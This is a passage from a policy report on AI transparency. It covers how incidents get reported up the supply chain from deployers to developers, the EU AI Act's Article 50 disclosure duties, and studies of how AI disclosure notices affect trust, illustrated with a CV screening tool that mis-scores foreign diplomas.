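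The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but not how common harms and serious incidents are. This matches the low scores for usage and impact in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Companies do report child sexual abuse material when people upload it or generate it with AI, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are.

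Companies' choices explain part of this pattern. As with tests before release, they have more reason to publish information that helps sell a product than information that could lead to a lawsuit. They have published warnings about risks to entry-level workers, but no research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains. They also seek feedback on security risks more than on wider safety concerns.

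People in the applicant's position rarely give feedback. The earlier review by Pratt and Tanjaya found that most developers had forms, email addresses or forums for comments, but seldom published summaries or explained what they did in response. A rejected applicant doesn't have an account with the developer and probably doesn't know its name. The recruiter could report a bad score to the developer only if the screening firm had built a button for it and passed the comments on.

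### Getting incident reports from deployers to developers

Developers can report to governments only what they know, and they rely on others to tell them what happens inside another company's product. Pratt and Tanjaya propose that companies throughout the supply chain systematically report incidents to a third party. They also want developers of open models to agree with application makers and hosting sites on who should watch for incidents. Public databases already collect reports from users and the press, but few companies contribute in a coordinated way.

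Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, an employer that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the screening firm immediately, and then the authorities. Repeatedly misreading Polish diplomas might not count as a serious incident, though. The Act also doesn't expressly require the screening firm to tell the model's developer. In the Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models promise to inform downstream companies and users of any channel they have for reporting serious incidents, but this doesn't oblige anyone to report.

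Suppose the screening firm notices that habit and wants to report it to the developer. It would meet several obstacles, though most of them leave it something useful to send:

| Obstacle | How it affects the firm | What the firm could still send |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confidentiality | The CVs and rankings belong to the employer's hiring process | The type of error, without the employer's name |
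| Privacy law | A CV is personal data that the applicant supplied to get a job | An invented CV that produces the same error |
| No-retention contracts | Nobody kept the original request and reply | The results of a new test, with the date and model version |
| Fear of liability | The report could become evidence in a discrimination case | A report through a third party that combines several companies' cases |
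| Open weights | The developer may offer no channel, and the firm may have altered the model | A public report on the site that hosts the model |

Invented CVs deal with the first two obstacles fairly well. The firm could send the developer 100 made-up CVs with Polish diplomas and the same 100 with equivalent British ones, along with both sets of scores. The developer could then repeat the test without seeing a real applicant's details. This works for errors the firm can reproduce, but less well for a single strange result that depended on one applicant's exact wording.

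Contracts that forbid retention are a harder problem, because the evidence may be gone before anyone knows it matters. If an applicant complained six weeks after her rejection, Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy of the exchange under the 30-day rule it introduced for its most capable models in June 2026. Under a no-retention contract, it would never have had a copy. The hiring firm can keep its own logs, but the model's version may have changed by the time the firm runs the CV again.

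Fear of liability is probably the strongest reason companies don't report problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether companies that develop AI systems or the customers that buy them should be held accountable. While that is uncertain, a firm that reports a fault may be admitting that it sold a defective product, and an employer that forwards complaints may be creating a record that it knew about discrimination. Reporting to a confidential third party would reduce the risk, though a court could still order the third party to hand over its files. Limited legal protection for prompt, honest reports would reduce it further, provided the applicant kept the right to sue.

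The Partnership on AI found that guidance on reporting the effects of open models is hard to put into practice, and that companies therefore report less. Hosting sites can count downloads, but a single download could serve one student or the screening firm's 300 employers. Surveys of companies that use open models would probably give better information than the developers can.

### What Article 50 requires people to be told

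End users and affected people need information too, and since 2 August 2026 Article 50 of the AI Act has required some of it. Gao divides the duties between companies that supply AI systems and those that use them:

| Who has the duty | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Supplier of a chatbot or similar system | Design it to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Supplier of a system that generates text, images, sound or video | Put a machine-readable mark in the output |
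| Deployer of a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features | Tell the people it is used on |
| Deployer that publishes a deepfake | Label it visibly |
| Deployer that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI wrote it |

A shop that uses cameras to read customers' expressions and choose advertisements, for example, must put up a clear sign. The Act's exceptions include chatbots that are obviously AI, and text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Suppliers outside the EU must comply if they sell there or if an organisation in the EU uses their output. The maximum fine is the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

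Suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, but deployers had no such extension. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, were on the first list of signatories to a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content. In August OpenAI was using signed records attached to files and an invisible watermark, which it had extended to audio. It planned to mark other forms of content, including text, as standards matured. The screening tool produces text, which is the hardest form to mark because anyone can retype or paraphrase it.

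Article 50 does very little for the job applicant. It doesn't require anyone to tell her about the tool that ranked her 212th, because she never interacts with it. If she used a chatbot on the employer's website, she would have to be told that it was an AI. The firm may have to mark the tool's two sentences of reasons as AI-generated, but the recruiter who reads them already knows that. The employer's specific duty to tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system begins only in December 2027. Until then, the applicant has to rely on other law, such as the data-protection rules that helped the Austrian customer whose phone contract depended on an automated credit check.

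Article 50 also doesn't require anyone to name the underlying model. A company can call its chatbot "Anna, your AI assistant" without saying whether it runs on a model from OpenAI, Google or Alibaba. The name would mean little to most people, but without it, someone who reads that a particular model marks down certain surnames can't tell whether that model assessed her. A journalist investigating 20 recruitment tools can't tell whether they are independent systems or the same model sold under different brands.

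Naming the model can be difficult for the screening firm, which may regard its choice of supplier as a trade secret and might use several models or change them often. A public page listing the models in use, with dates, would solve most of these problems without lengthening the notice. It would also let researchers connect a reported flaw to the products it affects.

### Whether notices change understanding or trust

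People often react strongly to learning that they are dealing with a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from a person or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as well as skilled staff. When it told customers at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. Customers who were told were curt with the same chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable.

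The experiment shows why companies may not volunteer such a notice. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales, but in the EU, Article 50 requires that people be told no later than the first interaction. The calls took place several years before today's chatbots, and customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly, so the effect could well be smaller now.

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found across 13 experiments that people can also lose trust in a person who admits to using AI. An employer that discloses its use of a screening tool might therefore look worse to applicants than a competitor that uses the same tool without disclosing it. This is an argument for requiring all employers to disclose their use of such tools.

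Explanations can affect trust differently from bare notices. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied 103 students on an online course whose grades from classmates were adjusted by an algorithm. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Giving them more detail, including the original marks, removed the benefit. A rejected applicant is much like a disappointed student, though she has more at stake.

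None of these experiments tested the notices that Article 50 requires, and all three measured trust or behaviour more than understanding. Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result, because if the screening tool misreads foreign diplomas, a good notice should make the recruiter trust it less when an applicant has one. A better experiment would give recruiters a tool with known faults and measure whether a notice helped them catch wrong scores without making them reject correct ones.

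A notice to job applicants should tell them something they can act on, which "We use AI in recruitment" does not. A more useful notice would say that a program ranked the application using the CV and job description, that no recruiter read it, and that the applicant can write to a named address to correct a mistake or ask for a person to review the application. To compare the two notices, an employer could send each to half of its rejected applicants and count how many in each group find a genuine error.
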